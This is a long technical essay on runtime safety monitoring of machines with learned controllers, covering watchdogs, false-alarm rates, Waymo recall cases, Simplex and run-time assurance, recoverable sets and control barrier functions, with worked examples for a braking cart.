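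### Faults in hardware and software

One of the simplest monitors is a watchdog, which *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024) describes as a hardware timer that the software must reset periodically. If the program in a robot's motion controller hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a stop. *Flexible Development of Dependability Services* (2019), on automation in the energy industry, discusses where to run a software watchdog. A watchdog on the same computer as the program it monitors detects a hang sooner, but a single fault is more likely to disable both.

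A program can also get stuck in a loop that includes the command to reset the watchdog. To guard against this, a design in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) requires the program to report from set points in its code within a time window, and the watchdog sends the program questions and checks the answers. An engineer could test a neural network similarly by feeding it a stored picture every second and comparing the output with the known result. This would reveal corrupted memory, but not errors the network learned in training.

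Another method is to give two sensors or processors the same job and compare their outputs. If the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance, at least one channel is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, so the system usually has to stop. With a third channel, the system can use the two that agree and keep running. The tolerance must be large enough that harmless differences don't stop the machine, but small enough to catch a drifting sensor. Comparing two copies of the same neural network reveals only hardware faults, because both copies make the same mistakes when given the same input.

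Diagnostic coverage measures how much such tests find. *Active Learning For Repairable Hardware Systems With Partial Coverage* (2025) defines it as a ratio of failure rates:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected failures ÷ rate of all failures

ISO 13849 defines diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous failures that a system's diagnostics detect. It grades coverage as low from 60 per cent, medium from 90 and high from 99. If a controller fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, 90 per cent coverage leaves 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour undetected, and 99 per cent leaves 2 × 10⁻⁸.

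High coverage is hard to achieve even for a small processor. In *New categories of Safe Faults in a processor-based Embedded System* (2020), a self-test program found 83.95 per cent of the simulated faults in a simple processor. Leaving out 5,434 faults that could not cause a failure raised the figure to 88.14 per cent. Both figures would be in the low band, but the comparison is rough because the experiment did not weight faults by how often they occur.

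*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, points out that a test also has to find the fault early enough for the system to respond. If a light curtain is tested once a day and workers interrupt it ten times an hour around the clock, a fault goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average, during which workers interrupt the curtain about 120 times.

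### Leaving the operational design domain

Some limits of an ODD are easy to check. A position sensor and a map show whether a car is on an approved road, and a clock shows whether it is within permitted hours. Weather is harder to check because the car has to measure it with sensors that bad weather impairs.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives the example of automated trucks that drive between depots and whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The manufacturer has to show that a truck measures the snowfall correctly, classifies the measured value as outside the ODD, and starts a minimal risk manoeuvre in response to that classification. The general template behind the example had left out the last step.

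If the truck mistakes heavy snow for light snow, it doesn't start the manoeuvre and keeps driving in conditions it was not designed for. The paper suggests tracking how often the trucks miss heavy snowfall, then changing the sensors or restricting the ODD if the rate is too high. The manufacturer would need an independent record of the weather for this, because the trucks' own data wouldn't show which heavy snowfalls they had missed.

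A monitor should also react before the vehicle reaches a limit. Brettin and colleagues note that a manoeuvre that starts at the border of the ODD takes place as the vehicle leaves it, in conditions the system may not handle. The motorway car in the previous section needed 524 metres to stop after its request to the driver. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that identify an approaching limit and restrict the vehicle's operation before normal driving becomes unsafe.

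In July 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported to the US road safety regulator that its cars could enter freeway construction zones, which do not appear on any permanent map, and drive through them at speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The cars either did not recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The problem continued into the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a remedy. The suspension in effect replaced a limit the cars could not reliably detect (closed lanes) with one they can look up on a map (freeways).

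Even a perfect ODD monitor would not detect that a network had misread an ordinary scene in good weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) also points out that engineers often use trained models because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

### Why a network's own confidence is a poor trigger

An obvious way to catch a network's mistakes is to stop the machine whenever the network is unsure. A network that classifies images calculates a raw score z for each class it knows and usually converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

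pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

People often read the largest p as the network's confidence. Suppose the network in the robot cell has only two classes, "casting" and "empty bin", and gives a grey glove the scores 6 and 1. The confidence in "casting" is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3 per cent. This only means the glove looks much more like a casting than an empty bin, because the network has no output for "neither".

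Training makes overconfidence worse, because it keeps widening the gaps between the network's scores even after the network classifies its training pictures correctly. Dario and colleagues list excessive confidence in wrong predictions among the known weaknesses of deep networks. The same weights produce both the prediction and the confidence score, so whatever makes the prediction wrong can also raise its confidence score.

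Calibration adjusts the confidence to match how often the network is right. If the network is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the predictions it makes with 90 per cent confidence are correct. A common method is to divide all raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, which is chosen using pictures that the network did not see in training. With a temperature of 2.5, the confidence for the glove falls from 99.3 to 88 per cent.

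This calibration adjustment makes it easier to choose a threshold, but it does not help the monitor catch more mistakes. With two classes, the adjustment leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so a monitor that stops the arm for the least confident 1 per cent of pictures would stop it for the same pictures as before. The calibration may also become inaccurate when the lighting changes.

An ensemble is a group of networks, perhaps five, trained from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to match on familiar pictures and differ on unfamiliar ones, so the monitor triggers when the outputs differ too much. Running five networks takes about five times the computing power of running one. If the training pictures never included a glove, all five networks may still classify a glove as a casting.

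Out-of-distribution detection checks whether the input resembles the training data. The monitor may measure how far a picture's internal features are from those of the nearest training pictures. Another method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the training pictures, and raises an alarm if that network reconstructs a new picture badly. Either method might flag the glove without identifying it.

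Dario and colleagues warn that unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error. A network may process an unfamiliar image correctly and still fail on one that looks ordinary. They therefore treat detecting inputs on which a particular model will fail as a separate task from detecting unfamiliar inputs, although many of the same techniques work for both.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The developer takes, say, 999 labelled pictures not used in training and gives each a score, which is high when the network gave the true answer little weight. For the set to contain the true answer 99 per cent of the time, the developer uses the 990th-smallest score as the limit. The set for a new picture then contains every answer that scores no higher than the limit. If the set contains both "hand" and "no hand", the machine stops.

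The set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 99 per cent, whichever network is used, provided the new picture comes from the same conditions as the 999. This is the strongest mathematical guarantee of the methods here, but it is an average over all pictures, so the failures may all be pictures of hands in dark gloves. A failure rate of 1 per cent is also high for a safety function. At ten pictures a second, it allows an average of 360 wrong sets an hour.

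### How SafeML changes the reported state

SafeML detects out-of-distribution inputs by comparing the statistical distribution of new inputs with that of the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a leader at close range. A network trained on German traffic signs read the speed limit for the vehicles.

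For each sign, SafeML calculated the Wasserstein distance between the picture and the training pictures of the predicted class. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. SafeML then estimated how often a random sample of the training data would be at least that far away. If the estimate was 1 per cent or less for the red, green or blue channel, it flagged the picture as unreliable. For example, it flagged an 80 km/h sign that the network had read as 120.

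The flag, the vehicle's speed, its distance to the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors went into a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence. The network calculated a probability for each of six states, from S0 (fully safe) to S5 (critical failure of the learned model). In S5, the vehicle switches to a simpler fallback mode, such as limited adaptive cruise control.

| | Cases | Most probable state |
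|---|---|---|
| Without SafeML, sign misread | 3 | "Fully safe" in two (42 per cent), "elevated risk" in one (32 per cent) |
| With SafeML, picture flagged | 8 | "Critical ML failure" in all eight (42 to 54 per cent) |

Without SafeML, nothing flagged a possible misreading of the sign, so a misreading that made the speed look legal also made the state look safe. One of the two "fully safe" cases is listed with a speed of 80 km/h and a limit of 30. With SafeML, the flag outweighed normal speed and distance readings.

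Two of the eight flags were false alarms on signs that the network had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues call the resulting fallback non-disruptive, which is fair for a single change to cruise control but less so if the change happens at every dark sign. They also acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors. The experiment shows that the mechanism works as designed, but a handful of chosen cases cannot show how often it would work on a road. Comparing pixel brightness may also miss a misread sign in good light, because signs for 30 and 80 have almost the same colours.

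### Whether acting on an alarm helps

Researchers usually judge a monitor by how many failures it predicts and how early. *RESCUE* (2026) also considers whether anyone should act on the monitor's alarms. It examines monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements.

The experiment tested 15 combinations of a monitor and a test setting against five criteria for detection and timing. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks. But in all 15 combinations, acting on the alarms led to results no better than never intervening. Only five combinations did better than random alarms at the same rate, and a deliberately reversed dummy monitor also did better than random alarms in all four of its settings. Changing what the robot did after an alarm sometimes improved the results, but not enough to make a monitor worth having.

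*Dual Stress* (2026) reports a much better result for a planner that calculates its path by optimisation rather than with a learned model. The researchers replayed 85 simulated scenarios that had ended in a collision, this time braking fully from the moment of the alarm. This prevented 82 of the collisions, or 96.5 per cent. The most useful comparison after *RESCUE* would be the same braking at times without an alarm. The researchers had not yet tried this, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the timing of the alarm and how much from braking at all.

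Such tests can include very few real hazards. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares monitors for a driving model that writes out its reasoning, including some that check whether the planned path matches that reasoning. Its test set had 91 safe cases and only nine unsafe ones, so one more detection would change a monitor's detection rate by 11 percentage points. The monitors that did not read the reasoning caught between zero and four of the nine.

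### The false-alarm problem

Real hazards are also rare in operation, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a car's learned model ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 check out of 10,000. This seems a low rate, but it adds up:

10 × 3,600 × 1/10,000 = 3.6 false stops per hour

If a real hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours, the car makes 3,600 false stops for each true one. To cut that to one false stop per true stop, the monitor would have to raise a false alarm only once in 36 million checks.

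The false-alarm rate per check is therefore misleading. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a paper on language-model monitors, instead defines the false-alarm risk as the probability of at least one alarm during a whole safe sequence. For a safe half-hour drive with 18,000 checks, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of a false alarm, this risk is 1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 83 per cent.

These figures are for independent checks, but consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so false alarms come in clusters. If a typical cluster lasts ten checks and the car stops once per cluster, the rate falls to 0.36 false stops per hour, which is still 360 for each true stop.

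False stops injure people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, citing a TechCrunch investigation, describes sprains and whiplash among test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. False stops also endanger the vehicle behind, as the simulations of remotely driven cars showed.

A persistence filter ignores an alarm until it has lasted for several checks. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), one of the monitors for simulated driving intervenes after three consecutive high-risk readings and releases control after five low-risk ones. The longer wait before release keeps the car from switching back and forth.

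If the checks were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28 million hours, which would solve the problem. But when false alarms cluster, each might have a 90 per cent chance of continuing at the next check, which gives the average cluster of ten. In that case, 81 per cent of clusters last for at least three checks, so the filter removes only about a fifth of the false stops.

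Requiring three detections in a row also delays true alarms. At ten checks a second, the third reading comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time. If the monitor recognises the hazard in only 80 per cent of checks, it needs an average of 4.8 checks to get three detections in a row, compared with 1.25 to get one. This adds an average delay of about 0.35 seconds, or 4.9 metres. In the robot cell, the designer would have to include the filter's longest delay in the response time T and move the sensor further away.

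A graded response starts mildly and becomes stronger if the alarm persists. For example, a car at 50 km/h might wait half a second for confirmation and then brake at 8 m/s².

| First half-second | Total distance to a standstill |
|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 12.1 m |
| Gentle braking at 2 m/s² | 17.1 m |
| No braking | 19.0 m |

Gentle braking makes false alarms much easier to tolerate, but it recovers less than a third of the distance lost by waiting. Graded responses therefore suit hazards that develop over seconds, such as thickening fog, better than sudden ones, such as a person stepping off the kerb.

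The response also has to reach its final stage, such as a full stop, when necessary. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross, so they could still drive into the water. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars operate and updated their maps, according to NHTSA.

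Because statistical alarms are hard to tune, some designs use a physical condition to trigger the safe state instead, such as whether the machine can still stop in the space available.

### A human command to stop

People near a machine can notice dangers its sensors miss, such as a colleague's sleeve caught in the gripper, so their command to stop has to override the controller. If the controller could block the command whenever it detected no danger, the command would fail when the controller had missed a real one. An emergency stop therefore acts through its own hardware.

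Stop commands should also take priority because a worker who presses the button for no reason loses the factory only a few minutes, while an arm that keeps moving after a justified stop command may crush someone. Commands to start or continue should not have the same priority, because the person giving them may be mistaken too. In the robot cell, a start command only permits movement, and the light curtain can still prevent it.

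When a passenger tells a car to stop, the car should sometimes drive to a safer place first. A passenger who feels ill in a tunnel, for example, wants to get out of it before stopping. Engadget describes a "Pull Over" command in Waymo's cars that makes the car look for a safe place to stop, and Tesla's Cybercab has both a similar option and a separate "Stop" button. Letting the car choose where to stop is reasonable as long as its perception is working. It makes less sense if the passenger wants to stop because the car is driving erratically.

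### A police officer directing traffic

A police officer in a junction has to signal a self-driving car by raising a hand, because the officer has no stop button. The car detects that signal with the same cameras and learned models that control its driving, so the command is not independent of the system it is meant to override. A rule that gives the officer priority has no effect if the software doesn't recognise the gesture or doesn't retain it.

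Waymo's recall of November 2026 involved the second of these errors. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises the company's filing. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction appeared clear, the car entered it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

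The software had apparently followed the order only while the officer was visible. A human driver would have remembered the signal and waited for the lorry between them to pass. Waymo began rolling out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to TecnoAndroid and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers reports that the recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

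In principle, the car can fix this by storing the command until something cancels it, just as the robot cell stays stopped until someone presses the reset. But nobody presses a reset at a junction, where the officer may wave the car on or just walk away when the traffic lights work again. If the car never cancels the order by itself, it will eventually block the junction, and if it cancels the order after a fixed ten seconds, a slow lorry can cause the same accident again. The car could ask remote staff, though they can be overwhelmed when many cars ask at once, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco.

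Waymo had already had a similar problem with school buses, whose signals are much easier to recognise. Its cars stopped for the buses but moved off before the buses had switched off their flashing lights or retracted their stop arms, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Straits Times reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the recall remedy.

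A self-driving car also needs rules for whose commands to follow. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what should happen if the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer. A sensible default is to obey a stop signal from almost anyone, at least briefly, and to require more evidence before following a signal to go. But anyone could then trap a passenger by standing in front of the car with a raised hand. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that regulators should make manufacturers specify when a person with legitimate authority can override the vehicle, and test those rules along with its driving.

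Some orders involve no gesture. In California, police slow a whole freeway by weaving across all lanes with their lights on, which drivers understand as an instruction to stay behind. According to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake one of these rolling roadblocks and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked the shoulder too.

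## Switching from a learned controller to a fallback controller

A monitor's alarm helps only if something other than the learned controller can then take control of the machine. In the robot cell, a stop circuit is enough, but a vehicle may need to steer while it brakes. A common design is the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified learned controller runs the machine until a verified monitor triggers a switch to a verified fallback controller.

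Lui Sha, the computer scientist whose group developed this approach, explains it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). He imagines a programmer who has a slow sorting routine that is proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast routine can rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and a short check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow routine sorts the items instead. The output is therefore correct however bad the fast routine is.

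Checking a command to a machine is harder than checking that a list is sorted, because there may be no way to tell whether steering left, for example, was right. Sha's monitor instead checks whether the fallback controller could still handle the state the command would lead to. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise, the monitor allows the command without establishing that it is right.

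The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement without machine learning. Its normal flight control software is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the 747's laws can handle.

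The fallback controller does not have to do the same job as the learned one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines controlled by large pretrained models, calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, a learned controller might take a delivery robot across a city, while the fallback controller can only stop the robot.

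### Run-time assurance and the patterns in TR 5469

In aviation, the approach is called run-time assurance. The standard for using it on unmanned aircraft is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes four components that the designer must develop to the level of rigour the safety assessment requires. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor evaluates the aircraft's behaviour, a switch selects one source of commands, and one or more recovery functions serve as fallback controllers. These components can guard any function that lacks the usual evidence of safety, including a neural network or a human pilot.

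The standard uses two limits. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, it has left the safe state and the system has failed. Crossing the inner limit triggers the switch to the recovery function, early enough for that function to keep the aircraft within the outer limit.

ASTM also defines where the protection applies. If D_F is the set of conditions in which at least one recovery function works, and D_M the set in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, the coverage is their overlap:

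D = D_F ∩ D_M

If a drone can always climb away from the ground but its altimeter is unreliable over water, the fallback system can't be counted on to protect it there. The designer has to make sure that nobody relies on the system over water.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes a pattern called detection with switching for machines that use AI. A monitor checks for abnormal inputs, outputs or internal signals in the learned model, and if it finds any, a backup designed without AI takes over. The backup may be another controller or a power cutoff. For a machine with inertia, the monitor must also confirm that the backup can still reach the safe state without breaking a limit on the way.

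In the second pattern, a supervision function confines the model's outputs to a safe range, and the model controls the machine within that range. Choosing the range is difficult. If a cart must not exceed 0.5 m/s near a shelf, a fixed limit of 0.5 m/s is safe but slows the cart throughout the warehouse. TR 5469 warns that such simple limits can make the model behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for using a model. The limit should depend on the machine's state, such as its speed and its distance from the shelf.

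### The recoverable set

Both patterns depend on knowing which states the machine can still reach safety from. Let x be the machine's state, for example its position and speed, and let A be the set of admissible states, those that break no safety limit. A machine in A may already be unable to avoid leaving it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in A because it has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

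The recoverable set R is smaller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it by two properties:

- every state in R is admissible, so R ⊆ A
- if the fallback controller takes over in any state in R, all later states are also in R

Suppose the monitor makes a decision at regular intervals. Each time, it predicts where the learned controller's command would take the machine before the next decision. If the whole predicted path lies in R, it lets the command through, and otherwise it switches to the fallback controller. The machine then never leaves R, for the following reasons:

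1. The machine starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at some decision. If the monitor accepts the command, the machine stays in R until the next decision, because the monitor has checked exactly that.
3. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback controller takes over from a state in R, and the machine stays in R by the definition of the set.
4. In both cases the machine is in R at the next decision, so steps 2 and 3 apply again, and so on indefinitely.
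5. Every state in R is admissible, so the machine never breaks a safety limit.

The proof does not depend on how the learned controller works, so the controller can be a network with billions of weights, and its developers can retrain it every night without changing the proof.

The designer can also avoid having the monitor predict the effect of each command by calculating the farthest the state can move in one decision period and shrinking R by that distance. While the state is inside the smaller set, no command can take it out of R before the next decision.

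For a simple machine, an engineer can write R as a formula. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this becomes impractical for complicated machines, and that the monitor can instead simulate the fallback controller from the predicted state. The state is recoverable if the simulated machine breaks no limits and reaches a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as a standstill or, for an aeroplane, flying in a safe circle. However, small errors in the simulation grow with its length. For humanoid robots, some researchers train a network to estimate R.

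### A cart approaching an obstacle

A driverless cart travels towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its brakes are guaranteed to slow it by 1 m/s every second. If d is the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed in metres per second, the cart can stop in time when

d ≥ v² ÷ 2

This inequality describes the recoverable set. Under full braking, d and v² ÷ 2 shrink at the same rate, so a cart that satisfies the inequality keeps satisfying it until it stops. At 2 m/s, the cart needs 2 metres to stop.

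However, the cart cannot brake at once. Suppose the monitor's next decision is up to 0.1 seconds away, sensing and computing take 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need 0.1 seconds to take hold. During these 0.3 seconds the cart covers another 0.6 metres at constant speed, so the monitor must trigger the switch at 2.6 metres.

This assumes the learned controller keeps the cart at constant speed until the brakes act. If it can still accelerate the cart at 1 m/s², the cart covers 0.3 × 2 + ½ × 1 × 0.3² = 0.645 metres during the delay and reaches 2.3 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 2.3² ÷ 2 = 2.645 metres, so the switching distance is 3.29 metres. In ASTM's terms, the inner limit is 3.29 metres from the wall and the outer limit is at the wall.

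| What the designer allows for | Switching distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| Braking only | 2.00 m |
| Braking after a 0.3 s delay at constant speed | 2.60 m |
| The same delay with acceleration at 1 m/s² | 3.29 m |
| The same again, on a floor that slopes down by 2 per cent | about 4.1 m |

The acceleration adds 0.69 metres, more than the delay itself does. A designer can avoid this extra distance by adding the second TR 5469 pattern, a limiter that blocks further acceleration within, say, 5 metres of an obstacle. The limiter is then part of the safety function and has to meet the same requirements as the monitor.

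### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on assumptions that are hard to meet. One is that the monitor has an accurate measurement of the machine's state. If the cart's sensor reports the wall as 0.2 metres farther away than it is, the cart brakes 0.2 metres too late and can hit the wall at up to about 0.6 m/s.

The model of the machine also has to be right, and disturbances have to stay within the range the designer allowed for. On a floor that slopes down by 2 per cent, gravity adds about 0.2 m/s² to the acceleration and reduces the braking deceleration by the same amount. A cart whose designer assumed a level floor switches at 3.29 metres and hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

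Finally, the fallback controller and the hardware it acts through have to work. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex was designed for software failures. A physical failure can change how the machine moves, so the original recoverable set may no longer be correct. For example, a cart with a worn brake has a smaller recoverable set than the one its monitor uses. If the monitor simulates the fallback controller, somebody can measure the wear and update the simulation. With a fixed formula, the designer has to assume worn brakes from the start.

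Sha also requires the software to prevent faults in the complex component from corrupting the simple one, and to run the simple one on time. Sha's group therefore worked on putting the simple, verified component directly into a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system could not affect it.

### Correcting each command instead of switching

The cart's monitor does nothing until the cart reaches the switching distance, then brakes fully. A gentler method corrects each command just enough to keep the machine safe. It uses a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside.

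For a machine whose state changes as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the defining requirement is that in every safe state some available command satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. So h is allowed to fall quickly far inside the set, but only slowly near the edge and not at all on the edge. At each moment, a filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the learned controller's output.

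For the cart, h = d − v² ÷ 2. If α(h) is simply h per second and u is the acceleration, the requirement becomes

u ≤ (d − v² ÷ 2) ÷ v − 1

The table applies it to a cart travelling at 2 m/s, ignoring the delay.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 | 1 m/s² |
| 4 m | 2 | 0 |
| 3 m | 1 | −0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learned controller already brakes gently enough, the filter will never intervene. A steeper α would make the filter act later and more abruptly.

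The designer still has to find a suitable h, which is about as hard as finding the recoverable set. The distance d alone is not suitable because it shrinks at the cart's current speed whatever the command is, so the filter cannot satisfy the inequality by changing the command.

The method also depends heavily on the model, because the filter calculates every correction from it. If the brakes achieve only 0.8 m/s², then at the edge of the set and 2 m/s, h falls at 0.4 metres per second even though the filter commands full braking, and the cart leaves the set. Hobbs and colleagues describe a robust version, which requires the inequality to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. For the cart at 2 m/s, allowing for the weaker brakes moves the edge of the set from 2 to 2.5 metres. Switching also fails with a wrong model, but the designer can usually just move the threshold outwards.

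Filters also need a fallback controller in case the optimisation finds no permitted command. TR 5469 notes that barrier functions do not actively bring a machine back to safer states, and suggests using them to trigger a switch to a conventional stabilising controller. For machines with a reliable way to stop, it seems sensible to use the filter for small corrections and switch controllers when the filter is not enough.

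### Tests in flight and with learned controllers

In the best-documented aviation case, the fallback controller takes over from a human pilot rather than a learned controller. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system simulates a recovery manoeuvre and compares the predicted path with a terrain map. If the path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

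Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic recovery system took over as the instructor called a third time, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

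This was a real rescue, but it is little evidence of how often the system would fail. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98 per cent. If that means it works in 98 of 100 emergencies, its probability of failure on demand is 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band. That reliability is very valuable to an unconscious pilot, but it would be a weak basis for letting an unproven network fly the aircraft every day.

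*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft near a lead aircraft. Run-time assurance is meant to prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a permitted area, and a safety pilot can take control at any time. Some tests use a scripted controller instead of the network, which lets the testers steer towards a limit on purpose and see whether the run-time assurance acts.

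In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on path tracking for mobile robots. The learned controller had been trained to imitate another controller. The monitor could choose from several fallback controllers, and it calculated their safe regions for the current context while the robot was running. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. Such tests cover only the faults the researchers thought of, so they support the design but don't replace the proof.

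*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback controller with more extensive checks while the machine runs. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this can work because the monitor always stores a complete, checked plan that ends in a safe condition. The monitor accepts a new command only if it also has a checked plan that starts from the state the command would lead to. If the fallback controller proposes something dangerous or nothing at all, the machine carries out the stored plan.

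Even a neural network can then serve as the fallback controller. Only the checker and its model of the machine are verified, so an error in that model becomes more serious.

### When the monitor and the controller share a sensor

Simplex protects against bad decisions by the learned controller, but not against bad information that also reaches the monitor. For example, the cart's learned controller and monitor might both get the distance from the same camera. If the cart approaches a glass door and the camera registers an open corridor, the learned controller keeps going and the monitor calculates that this is safe.

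A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails in different situations from the first. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle 1 time in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's misses are glass doors, which neither can detect, both will miss the same obstacle about 1 time in 10,000. Adding an ultrasonic sensor, which can detect glass, would probably do more for safety than improving the camera.

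ASTM requires the input manager to check all data for consistency before the monitor or the recovery function uses it. In one of the standard's examples, a compass reading must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. This check rejects a reading of 5,000 but accepts a reading of 90 even if the aircraft is heading south. Comparing the reading with the aircraft's turns over the past minute catches more errors. The F-16 system does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a wrong attitude reading it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

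The problem is hardest when only a trained model can estimate the state the monitor needs. A cart can measure its distance to a wall with a simple laser, but no simple sensor reliably distinguishes a pedestrian about to step off the kerb from one waiting for a bus. If the monitor relies on a learned model for this distinction, the proof holds only as long as the model is right. Under TR 5469, a monitor may use AI, but the designer should justify how independent it is from the system it monitors. Most such monitors would have let the Cruise car pull away after the collision, because the car's representation of the scene did not include the pedestrian underneath it.

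For cars, a partial solution is to have the learned model identify who is ahead and the monitor make a cruder check, such as whether anything solid is in the braking path. This makes the monitor more independent of the model, but it will also stop the car for things that a better-informed controller would rightly ignore.

### Needless stops and repeated switching

Every allowance for delay, slopes and sensor errors makes the recoverable set smaller. With the 0.3-second delay and possible acceleration, the cart may approach a shelf half a metre away at no more than 0.49 m/s, although its brakes could stop it from 1 m/s in that distance. Jäger and colleagues call this the main limit of Simplex, because the learned controller can act freely only within the proven region of its fallback controller.

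On the F-16, concern about false activations changed the order of the system's requirements, which were first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers concluded from the results that an activation would not be a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid the ground. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

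A learned controller that never encountered the limits during training will keep running into them. Its developers can train it with the monitor or filter active, so that it learns to avoid the limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe this kind of training as an open area of research.

The quality of the learned controller also matters for safety, although it does not appear in the proof. Suppose the fallback controller fails in 1 of 10,000 activations, and each failure leads to a collision. If the learned controller triggers the fallback once in 1,000 hours, the collision rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, but if it does so once an hour, the rate rises to 10⁻⁴ per hour. This calculation supports ASTM's advice that designers not use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

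According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback controller in the original Simplex design stays in charge once it has taken over. The paper proposes returning control to the learned controller when that is safe, and retraining it on the situations in which it failed. But if the monitor returns control as soon as the cart is inside the set, the learned controller may immediately accelerate towards the wall again. The cart then alternates between throttle and brakes, which wears out the machine and alarms anyone on board.

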